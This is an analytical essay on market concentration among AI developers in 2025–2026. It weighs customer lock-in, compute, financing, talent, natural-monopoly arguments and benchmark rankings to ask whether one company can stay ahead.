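Anthropic gained customers without taking many away from OpenAI. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that 79 percent of Anthropic's customers in January 2026 also paid OpenAI, and that both companies were losing about 4 percent of their business customers a month. Ramp concluded that businesses were adding Anthropic and keeping OpenAI. Equal rates of loss don't prove this, since everyone who left OpenAI could have gone to Anthropic. But OpenAI lost customers equal to about 1.5 percent of all businesses in the data that month, while Anthropic gained about 3.5 percent, counting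 those who replaced its own losses. Most of Anthropic's new customers therefore can't have come straight from a cancelled OpenAI contract.

Programmers favored Claude early, so Anthropic may have had its own feedback loop among them. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, whose data developers generally leave out of training. Wang and colleagues credit Anthropic's gains to its newest models, which 75 percent of its customers in their survey were using. By their account, a better model brought the customers, but this doesn't explain how Anthropic came to have the better model.

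Which company leads depends on what one counts:

| Measure | Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses that pay the developer (Ramp) | October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| Business spending on direct access to models for software (Menlo Ventures) | 2026 | 55% | 31% |
| Large companies that use its models in production (Wang and colleagues) | January 2026 | 44% | 78% |
| US consumers who pay the developer (Egan and colleagues) | April 2026 | 0.5% | 2.4% |

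According to Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026), Ramp's customers tend to adopt technology earlier than typical businesses, and the data leave out employees who use free tools, whose inclusion would favor OpenAI. The data also leave out many of Google's customers, because businesses often get Gemini as part of Google's office software and don't pay for it separately. Ramp's measure gives a small shop with one subscription the same weight as a software company that spends millions. According to Ramp, 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of what its customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic.

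Spending is more concentrated than customer numbers, and the leader's lead in spending grew. According to Menlo Ventures, Anthropic's share of spending on direct access to models rose from 40 to 55 percent in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 27 to 31 percent and Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. The top two developers' combined share rose from 67 to 86 percent. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would two developers having better models for coding, where businesses spend the most.

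### Over a billion users each

ChatGPT has kept its lead among consumers. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026, up from more than 800 million in October 2025. Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to over 1 billion in the year to October 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. The two companies' totals are not comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but usually not as a weekly one.

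ChatGPT and Gemini both grew by roughly 50 percent. If ChatGPT's size were making it improve much faster than Gemini, it should have grown faster in percentage terms. Evans attributes the rapid gains of Gemini and Meta AI to a different advantage, distribution through their owners' existing products.

The two apps also had room to grow. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, an analysis of app-store data for seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, found little sign that the leading assistants took users from one another. Major product launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category.

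Even so, a large audience can start to shrink quickly. In February 2026 Evans wrote that almost no consumers were aware of Claude. By March its monthly downloads had tripled to 21 million, and ChatGPT's weekly users in the US had fallen for the first time in about two years, according to market research that PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gains On OpenAI Amid Rising Adoption Among Enterprises* (2026) cites from the *Financial Times*. OpenAI said it did not recognize the data and that ChatGPT had six times as many visits as the next largest AI app.

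### Customers who use several models

Many customers don't choose a single developer. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 81 percent of large companies were using or testing three or more model families, up from 68 percent less than a year before. In Ramp's data, 16 percent of all businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2026, or about 41 percent of those that paid either. By May that share had grown to 52 percent, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). This growth doesn't yet support Ramp's suggestion in February that businesses might be trying out a second supplier before settling on one, which should shrink the overlap.

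Customers' data gives a developer less of an advantage when those customers also use rival models. A person who asks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question gives all three developers data to learn from, so a lead in customers becomes a smaller lead in data. Among the active users who answered Awan and colleagues' survey, 82 percent had used at least two assistants in the past six months and 53 percent had used at least three. Respondents came mainly from online forums about technology, so ordinary users probably try fewer.

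Egan and colleagues found that subscribing to several AI services is common among paying consumers but has declined as each service has become able to do more. They interpret the decline as a sign of weaker lock-in, because if Claude and ChatGPT can do the same things, consumers have less reason to pay for both and lose less by switching. Their statistical model of demand supports this interpretation, since it shows that people differ a lot in how much they want AI at all but much less in which company they want it from. They add that a developer could still gain market power with consumers if it had a better model that rivals could not match.

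A company may also use several models, and try new ones as they come out, but keep its working systems with the same provider. In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures found that only 11 percent of teams had changed model providers in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider, as BigDATAwire reported.

### Open-weight models in business

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A business that runs one on its own machines sends no data back to the developer. If such models win customers, they do so without a data loop.

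Open-weight models' share of business use has risen, but from a low point. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated it at 19 percent in late 2024 and 13 percent in mid-2025. In the 2026 report, it rose from 11 percent back to 19 percent within a year. Open-weight models account for only 4 percent of spending. If the 19 percent and 4 percent figures cover the same purchases, businesses pay less than a fifth as much per token for open-weight models as for closed ones.

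Most use of open models seems to come on top of spending on closed models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that, in July 2026, 6.1 percent of businesses that use AI were paying a platform that serves open models, and that businesses buying AI for the first time still chose the American developers. Ramp's *Why low-cost AI models haven't slowed down American AI companies* reports that businesses that buy cheap models are among Ramp's fastest-growing customers and are also increasing their spending on closed American models.

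Open models can limit what a leader charges, even if few customers switch to them. In July 2026 Fable 5 was the most capable model on the market and cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A month after its release, Fable 5 made up only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. The loop requires customers to switch to the best model, and at that price most of them stayed with a cheaper one.

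### How much a change in market share can show

Anthropic's rise shows that OpenAI's early customers did not give it a lead in business that nobody could overcome. It is much weaker evidence of how hard it is for a customer to leave.

We can't tell from market share whether a leader's customers are locked in, because the market was growing too fast. Businesses spent 33 billion dollars on using AI in 2025 and 177 billion by September 2026, according to Menlo Ventures, so over 80 percent of the later spending was new. Suppose a leader has 60 percent of a market worth 100, and the market grows to 540. Even if all its old customers stay and it wins 40 percent of the new spending, its share falls to 44 percent.

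Cancellations are a more direct measure. If businesses keep leaving at 4 percent a month, about 61 percent of a developer's business customers will remain after a year. That is higher than the 20 to 45 percent for consumers, but businesses are hardly locked in.

A developer can charge customers more if they can't leave, so lock-in should also show up in prices. So far prices have fallen, which the economist Jason Furman, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026), credits to easy switching. The usual subscription has stayed at 20 dollars a month for three years while the product has improved, and the price of GPT-4-level performance has dropped from 20 dollars to 40 cents per million tokens. But a company that expects to lock customers in later also has a reason to sell cheaply now, so low prices alone don't show whether lock-in is a risk.

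Slower growth will better test whether customers keep a developer ahead. Kharazian wrote in the autumn of 2026 that far fewer businesses were buying AI for the first time, and that further growth would have to come from existing customers. Once the market stops growing, a challenger can gain share only by taking business from rivals. If SpaceXAI keeps gaining share then, switching is easy, but if shares stay fixed, early customers were worth more than they seemed in 2026.

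### Evans's condition

Evans thought in February 2026 that no AI developer had a network effect. About half a dozen organizations had models of similar ability and overtook one another every few weeks. Microsoft, Google and Instagram had once held positions that rivals could not break into however much they spent, and he knew of no mechanism that would give an AI developer such a position.

He named continuous learning as one development that could change this. Today a model's parameters stay fixed from its release until the next version. A model that learned continuously would keep improving as people used it, so a correction from one lawyer in the morning might improve the answer another lawyer got that afternoon. The developer with the most users would then improve its model fastest, and a rival could not catch up just by waiting for its next training run. Hagiu and Wright's theory supports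 this, because when a product improves while customers are using it, they have to guess which product others will choose.

Continuous learning would not be enough by itself to let customers keep a developer ahead. Businesses would have to let the model use what it learns from their work to serve other customers, including their competitors, and they now generally keep their data out of training. Extra lessons would also have to remain useful even with a billion users, and the developer would need enough compute to keep training on them.

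If businesses refused to share their data, a model might learn separately inside each company. An agent that had worked in a firm's accounts department for two years would know the firm's suppliers, exceptions and past mistakes, and replacing it would be like replacing an experienced employee. That would create much higher switching costs than today's memory features do. But those costs would help every developer keep its existing customers, including the developers in second and third place, so they would tend to keep market shares stable rather than let the leader take over the market.

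## How can control of compute, money and talent create a lead?

OpenAI lost its lead among businesses despite having the most customers. If resources rather than customer numbers keep a developer ahead, they must be resources that competitors can't copy. Economists call a good "rival" if one person's use of it leaves less for everyone else. AI chips are rival because a chip can't train GPT while it is training Claude. Training methods are non-rival, so when DeepSeek published the method behind R1, every other developer could use it without preventing DeepSeek from doing so. Data is as easy to copy as a method, although its owner can keep it secret.

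Copying a method takes less time than building a data center. Suppose a developer with few chips finds a better way to train models, and competitors learn about it. A competitor with ten times as many chips can apply it at ten times the scale within months, while the inventor may need years to get that many chips. In theory, the faster ideas spread, the more a lasting lead depends on compute.

No developer has cornered the supply of compute so far. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. Much of the rest probably ran smaller companies' models, open-weight models and systems that choose what people see on social media. OpenAI can therefore expand by outbidding a social network, without taking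 chips from Anthropic, though its bids still make chips more expensive for Anthropic. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

This slack could disappear quickly. If the two companies have 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples, they will have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. After that, one leading developer could increase its compute much faster than the world's supply grows only by taking share from another.

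### From money to a working data center

The largest AI data centers now draw about a gigawatt, enough electricity for around a million US homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and the rest mainly for buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) reports a Bloomberg estimate of $30 billion for a gigawatt site in Texas. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated up to $50 billion, according to The Information. The estimates may differ partly because a gigawatt can mean the power used by the servers alone or by the whole site, which uses about 1.3 times as much.

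In a model by Epoch AI, a gigawatt of servers costs about $8.5 billion a year, including running costs such as electricity and the upfront cost spread over the life of the equipment. The annual cost rises to $13 billion if the chips remain useful for three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Because chips eventually stop being useful, a developer has to keep buying them to maintain a lead.

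A company without that much money can borrow it. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of investment in US computing infrastructure, more than five times its annual revenue at the time. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding the plan. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a new company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go to the lenders, who can claim the chips if the payments stop. Broadcom, which earns more when Google's chips sell, promised to cover up to $29 billion of losses. Another $15.2 billion of loans pays for five data center sites, where Google guarantees the rent.

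The lenders charged 5.75 percent on the largest part of the chip debt, the $24 billion backed by Broadcom, and 8.5 percent on the part without that backing. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year. Broadcom's backing accounts for only some of this difference, because the lenders it protects are also repaid first.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of money is unlikely to hold back the leading developers soon. The Information, by contrast, says capital has become the main bottleneck, but it said this when introducing a discussion among specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave. A company without backing from Google or Broadcom may well find money harder to raise than Anthropic did.

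Electricity is harder to get quickly at any price. Salkunrakentaja's *Tekoälyn jättipanostukset törmäävät infrapulaan* (2026), a Finnish report, says large transformers now take up to five years to arrive, about twice as long as before. It cites Bloomberg's finding in April that up to half of the US data center projects planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, mainly for lack of electrical equipment. In an industry survey covered by UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026*, more than half of respondents said a grid connection typically takes one to two years, and nearly a third said it takes longer. Land that already has power has become a resource in its own right, and Exame reports that its price in the main US markets rose 51 percent in a year.

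The sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. Once a building has a roof, Epoch AI allows another 150 days for installing racks and networks before training can begin. These delays were shorter when a developer needed only a few chips and could rent them. Epoch AI expects the delays to grow further as developers come to depend on new data centers and new chip factories.

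A newcomer also has to match computing capacity that keeps growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If this continued, a company that spent two years copying today's largest site would open it when the record was about 11 times higher.

Renting a data center is faster than building one, but it can cost more. Colossus 1, the SpaceX data center that Anthropic took over, cost an estimated $12.9 billion with all its hardware, according to BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?*. Anthropic pays more than that each year in rent, though the rent also covers part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

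The same money buys different amounts of compute in different countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that building a data center, without the chips, costs $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. But US export controls restrict which chips Chinese data centers can use. Huawei's best AI system performs nearly twice as many operations per second as a comparable Nvidia system, but it costs three times as much and uses four times the power. China's cheaper construction offsets only part of this disadvantage.

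### What the compute buys

Scaling laws predict how much a model improves with more training compute. In the version Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, the model's error in predicting text is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much compute therefore lowers the error by about 11 percent, whether a developer starts from a small model or a large one.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, the working paper behind INET's summary, point out that this regularity makes large investments less risky. A company that buys ten times as many chips can expect a better model. But the law also implies that a rival with a tenth of the compute won't be hopelessly behind. It doesn't predict how much customers will value an 11 percent lower error. They may notice little difference, or they may find that an agent can suddenly finish a whole task.

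### Skilled staff

A researcher can work for only one developer at a time, so skilled staff are a rival resource too. Learning to build frontier models takes years, so higher salaries mostly move existing experts between developers. Korinek and Vipra argue that talent and compute reinforce each other, because researchers want to work where they can run large experiments. Developers therefore use their chips to recruit. When Meta was trying to catch up in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally courted top researchers, offering them very high pay and promising that Meta's new laboratory would have as much compute as any in the industry.

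A lead in talent is less secure than a lead in chips, because researchers can resign and take what they know with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. Elon Musk's xAI, which could pay for both staff and chips, had one of the three best models within 17 months of its founding in 2023. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter, though entering took much less money then than it does now.

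### Spreading the cost of a model

Korinek and Vipra describe an AI model as a product with a high fixed cost and a low cost per use. The developer pays for the first large stage of training once. Adapting the model to a particular job costs less, and answering a question costs less still. This produces economies of scale. It also produces economies of scope, because the same model can correct computer code, plan a holiday and give health advice, which spreads the training cost across many uses. A developer that trained a model only for lawyers would have to recover the whole cost from lawyers.

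Suppose a leader has 80 million customers, a rival has 20 million, and each company spends $10 billion on training. The table shows the cost per customer at different serving costs, meaning what it costs to run the model for that customer.

| Training cost | Serving cost per customer | Leader's total per customer | Rival's total per customer | Rival's cost relative to leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
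| $10 billion | $100 | $225 | $600 | 2.7 times |
| $10 billion | $1,000 | $1,125 | $1,500 | 1.3 times |
| $100 billion | $100 | $1,350 | $5,100 | 3.8 times |

The first two rows illustrate an argument by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by spending more on training. Then OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could also do better by reasoning for longer before answering, which uses more compute for every question. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that if most additional compute goes into running models, AI will be less like software, where serving one more customer costs almost nothing and a few large companies tend to dominate. Smaller developers may then have more room to compete.

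Higher serving costs help the rival because its disadvantage stays at $375 per customer in the first two rows, and $375 matters less to someone who is already paying over $1,000. A rival whose model was slightly better at legal work might be able to charge that much extra. In the third row, the leader and the rival both spend the additional money on training instead, and the disadvantage grows to $3,750 per customer, which few rivals could overcome.

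Serving costs have become important. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that someone who uses an AI service ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much. But developers also use long reasoning during training, to produce proofs and programs from which the next model learns. Ord recognizes that this could revive the old pattern, because the developer pays for this work once, however many customers it has. OpenAI's roughly even split between research and serving in 2025 suggests that neither cost was negligible.

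When a model is expensive to serve, having many customers is less of an advantage and having many chips matters more. A developer whose model takes little compute to run can serve the whole market from a modest number of data centers, but one whose agents reason for hours can run out of capacity. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's outages were driving some business clients to competitors. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much they will need, and those that buy cautiously lose customers when demand jumps. A shortage of chips can therefore keep one company from taking the whole market, since the leader can't serve everyone who wants its model.

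### Why a larger market may not hold more developers

Korinek and Vipra write that the rising cost of a frontier model reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. But the market is growing too, and they consider it unclear whether the cost or the market will grow faster. The economist John Sutton's theory in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) suggests that the cost is rising partly because the market is growing.

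Sutton distinguished costs set by technology from costs that companies choose. A salt producer needs a plant of a certain size and gains little by spending more. A company that competes on quality or advertising can always spend more to attract customers, and it gains more by doing so in a larger market. Its rivals then have to match its spending or lose their customers, so market growth raises spending per company instead of making room for more companies. Sutton called these chosen costs endogenous sunk costs, "sunk" because a company can't get the money back if it fails.

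A simple version of his model shows the difference. Let S be customers' total spending and N the number of equally good companies. Each company earns S/N² before it pays for development. If development costs a fixed amount F, companies enter until S/N² = F, so

N = √(S/F)

and a market four times as large holds twice as many companies. Now let each company choose its quality, u, at a development cost of u^β. A product that is 1 percent better then costs about β percent more to develop. Each company improves its product until a further improvement would no longer pay for itself, and companies enter until the last one only breaks even. The two conditions together give

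N + 1/N = 2 + β/2

The number of companies the market has room for does not depend on its size. With β = 3, there is room for three. If the market grows tenfold, each of them spends ten times as much on development, but there is still no room for a fourth.

For AI, the answer depends on how much customers value the improvements that come from additional compute. If a model's value rose only in line with the fall in its prediction error, ten times the compute would raise that value by about 12 percent. β would then be about 20, and the market could hold eleven developers. If ten times the compute instead doubled the model's value, β would be 3.3 and the market could hold three, even under the same scaling law.

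Sutton tested his theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, larger national markets could be much less concentrated. But a few companies held much of the market even in the largest countries when they advertised heavily. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, while its market was growing fast. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since a developer might spend just as much if it expected a technical breakthrough.

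The model also assumes that a company has to pay for its own quality and that customers agree on what quality is. If rivals can cheaply copy what the leader paid for, extra spending attracts fewer customers than it otherwise would, and the spending race may stop earlier. If programmers prefer Claude and mathematicians prefer GPT, neither company can win everyone by outspending the other. Both assumptions matter in the dispute over whether AI is a natural monopoly.

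### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. In symbols, C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C(Q) is the total cost of producing quantity Q, and Q₁ and Q₂ add up to Q. Railways are the classic example, because building a second line between two towns means paying for track again, even if the first line could carry every passenger.

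The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that AI has the structure of a natural monopoly. Training is expensive and each answer is cheap, so the average cost falls as use grows. The company with the most users also collects the most data. Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, another legal scholar, argue that the government should act before one company wins, because an established monopolist would fight regulation harder. The government could regulate AI companies' prices and products as it does those of utilities, pay for competitors, set up a public provider or require more democratic governance.

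In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the online edition of the *Minnesota Law Review*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that training costs are small compared with the size of the market. They suggest GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train, while OpenAI spent around $5 billion on serving its users and took in more than $13 billion in 2025.

Goldstein and Salib's figures leave out most of the fixed cost, because a developer runs many experiments for every model it releases. OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. If half of that went to research, the fixed cost was about $8 billion. On Goldstein and Salib's figures, dividing the same customers between two developers would raise the total cost from $6 billion to $7 billion, or by 17 percent. With a fixed cost of $8 billion, it would rise from $16 billion to $24 billion, or by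 50 percent. One company would be cheaper in both cases, so AI meets the definition of a natural monopoly. The practical question is whether competition is worth the extra cost.

Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that followers don't have to pay what the leader paid. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, so after two years a follower needs an eighth as much. Their example is DeepSeek's V3, which was far better than the original GPT-4 but cost just over $5 million to train, not counting earlier research, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. A leader can therefore charge monopoly prices only for what followers' models can't yet do. They write that railways wouldn't have been much of a monopoly problem either if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century.

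Fast followers limit the price of last year's abilities, but they don't necessarily close the gap at the frontier. One developer can stay six months ahead even in a market with low prices and many sellers. Training gets cheaper for the leader too, and it can spend the savings on a larger model. Businesses still spend little on open-weight models, many of which come from followers.

Goldstein and Salib also question whether a high fixed cost is enough to keep a company ahead. A factory that makes all the world's ping-pong balls has low costs only until it reaches capacity. After that, a second company can expand production just as cheaply. The comparison fits data centers better than models, because a developer can copy a trained model onto new chips without training it again, though it still has to obtain the chips.

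Goldstein and Salib's case on regulation is stronger. A utility regulator typically accepts a single supplier and sets its prices and quality. This works for water because everyone knows what the product should be, but leading AI researchers disagree about which methods will work, and several companies can try different ones. Goldstein and Salib cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that companies innovate most when they face serious competition but can still profit from success. Goldstein and Salib think a few frontier developers with followers close behind may come near that ideal. They recommend doing nothing for now, though this recommendation depends on the followers staying close.

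### Cloud companies with their own models

Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, and they agree that both look more concentrated than the market for models. A company could therefore gain a lead in chips or cloud computing even if Goldstein and Salib are right about models. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. It uses some of this for Gemini and rents some to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

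Korinek and Vipra warn that a company that sells computing power and also develops its own models could refuse chips to a rival or serve it last. Their main example in 2024 was Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing its own models. OpenAI has since signed contracts with Google and Amazon, and Google has even guaranteed rent on Anthropic's data centers. Google evidently expects to earn more from Anthropic as a customer than it would gain by weakening it. That might change if Google came to believe that the best model would be worth far more than its cloud income.

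Owning several stages of production can also create a lead without harming anyone. Suppose a chip costs $100 to make, the chip company adds a 50 percent markup, and the cloud company adds 20 percent on top of that. An independent developer pays $180, while a company that did everything itself would pay $100. Google designs its own chips and so avoids some of these markups. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that customers can benefit too, through lower prices.

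### Remedies aimed at resources

A leader forced to share its data still has its own copy, but a chip that a regulator assigns to a newcomer is no longer available to anyone else. Korinek and Vipra's proposals therefore mostly concern the terms on which companies buy, rent and merge.

Korinek and Vipra want competition authorities to have stronger powers to block takeovers in advance, since a buyer can absorb a startup's knowledge before a court undoes the deal. Authorities would also have to look beyond formal mergers. In March 2024 Microsoft acquired the AI developer Inflection's talent without buying the company, by hiring its founders and most of its staff and paying it $650 million for a license. Blocking such a deal wouldn't necessarily save the startup. Korinek and Vipra suspect that Inflection gave up partly because the market could no longer support so many developers.

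Korinek and Vipra think exclusive contracts between cloud companies and developers deserve the same scrutiny. A related remedy would require a cloud company to offer competing developers the same prices and terms as its own laboratory. Korinek and Vipra propose such duties mainly for access to AI models, but the same reasoning applies to chips. This rule would be difficult to enforce during a shortage, when the important question is who gets the next 100,000 chips, and a company can always find a reason to put its own project first. In the November 2024 version of their paper, Korinek and Vipra became more cautious, describing the concentration risks as something authorities "may want to analyze" rather than something they should prevent.

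Separating cloud companies from AI developers would go further. If Google had to sell its AI laboratory, its cloud business would have no reason to favor Gemini over Claude. But Gemini would lose cheap access to chips, and one of the strongest competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic might fall behind. A stricter rule that also stopped cloud companies from investing in developers or guaranteeing their debts would cut off much of the money that has allowed independent developers to compete.

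A government could also provide compute itself, as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource aims to do for university researchers. Supporting a frontier developer would cost far more. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of computing capacity costs $8.5 billion a year, and the government would have to bid for the same scarce chips as everyone else. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public developer would succeed when private investors are already spending so much. Korinek and Vipra write that safety should take priority over competition if the risks become serious enough.

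Increasing the supply of compute could help newcomers without taking any from others. Faster grid connections and more electrical transformer factories would make it easier for newcomers to build data centers, and would reduce the value of the sites and contracts that the leaders secured early. But the leaders could use the new capacity too, and US transformer makers need another two to three years before their expansion does much to ease the shortage.

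## Does more compute in fact put a developer ahead?

If control of compute keeps a developer ahead, the companies with the most chips should have the best models, perhaps after some months spent putting the chips to use. Epoch AI combines models' results on many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows the best score each developer had reached by mid-June 2026 and its estimated compute, in millions of H100 equivalents, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

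| Developer | Compute, end of 2024 | Compute, end of 2025 | Best score by mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 161.3 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 155.1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 161.0 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Meta | 0.25 | 1.00 | 154.6 (Muse Spark) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 148.9 (Grok 4.3) |

The order by compute at the end of 2025 is almost the same as the order by score, with only Google and Anthropic switching places. If compute had nothing to do with ability, a match at least this close would happen by chance about once in 24 tries. Epoch AI's ranges for Google's and Anthropic's compute overlap, so Anthropic may have had more compute than Google.

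These figures don't show how long the delay is. The order of compute at the end of 2025 fits the models available then about as well as it fits those of June 2026. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the best models, in that order, with SpaceXAI ahead of Meta. The order of compute at the end of 2024 fits the models at both dates less well, mainly because Meta had the third-most compute but weak models. Compute and model quality could also match because good models attract the money that buys chips.

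The compute figures are less exact than they look. OpenAI has disclosed that the electrical power its chips use grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on a leaked memo in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year might explain the difference. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of Google's AI compute goes to DeepMind, and its range runs from a third to two-thirds, with an even wider range for Meta.

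### First place changes hands

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes another index. Its current version combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Google took first place in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored three points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.1, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* reported. GPT-5.2 had overtaken it by the index's next revision, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

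Anthropic took the lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in early February 2026 (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Google regained it later that month, 57 points to 53 (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). On April 23, Artificial Analysis named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the new leader. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June, nearly five points ahead of any other developer's best model (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1 at about 40 percent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis.

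On October 28 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Twelve days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which took the lead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second in mid-November. Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis described as a small gain over Carbon, then came third.

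First place passed from one developer to another at least seven times in a year, always among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. These three developers also had the most compute at the end of 2025. Compute seems to affect which companies can compete for first place more than which of them holds it in a given month.

Changing the tests in an index can shift a model's score by more than the usual gap between the leading models. Artificial Analysis replaces tests once the best models have mastered them, because they no longer show which model is better. It removed three in the winter of 2025–26. A more radical revision came a day before Carbon's result, according to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, a report in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had tied in September, but on the new version Astra scored 57 and Fable 5.1 scored 49. Rankings also differ between indexes.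 For June, Epoch AI's index shows GPT-5.5 Pro level with Fable 5, while Artificial Analysis had Anthropic well ahead.

Rankings also leave out models the public can't use. Artificial Analysis called Fable 5 the first public model of the Mythos class. In April, when GPT-5.5 took first place, Anthropic was already letting selected organizations use Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of that class. So Anthropic may have been ahead about two months before the ranking showed it.

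### What a compute lead is worth in months

Two trends from earlier sections give a rough idea of how far ahead extra compute should put a developer. The compute in frontier models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. The compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months, so each unit of compute achieves 2.8 times as much after a year. Together, they multiply the effective compute behind the best models by about 11.6 a year.

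Suppose a rival uses the same methods as the leader, but the leader always trains with k times as much compute. The rival then reaches the leader's present level after

lag in months = 12 × ln(k) / ln(11.6)

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, which gives a lag of two months, and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI, which gives a lag of five months. A tenfold lead in compute gives a lag of 11 months.

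The formula assumes both companies put the same share of their compute into training. In 2025 Anthropic put most of its compute budget into research and training, while OpenAI put in about half, so the gap in their research compute was probably smaller than the gap in their total compute. A two-month lag is also about as long as the time between major releases, so either company can be in front depending on who released last.

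If the resource explanation is right, the lead should change often when the top companies have similar amounts of compute, and a company with much less should trail by a visible margin. Some companies, though, have done worse than their compute would suggest.

### Companies that trailed despite their chips

The chips Meta had in 2024 were not enough by themselves to put it ahead. Late that year it finished building a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would train frontier models there. According to Epoch AI, it trained Behemoth, the largest version of its Llama 4 model, on 32,000 H100s and never released it. Meta then spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and hired researchers from its rivals. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored about as well on Epoch AI's index as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier.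 Meta's compute also roughly quadrupled during 2025, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the new staff.

SpaceXAI is a more extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored 150.0 to Grok 4's 147.1. Epoch AI labels both compute estimates speculative, and the error ranges of the two scores overlap. Even so, that much extra compute should have given Grok a clear lead. In April 2026 Grok 4.3 still scored below GPT-5, then eight months old. The formula would have put SpaceXAI about five months behind.

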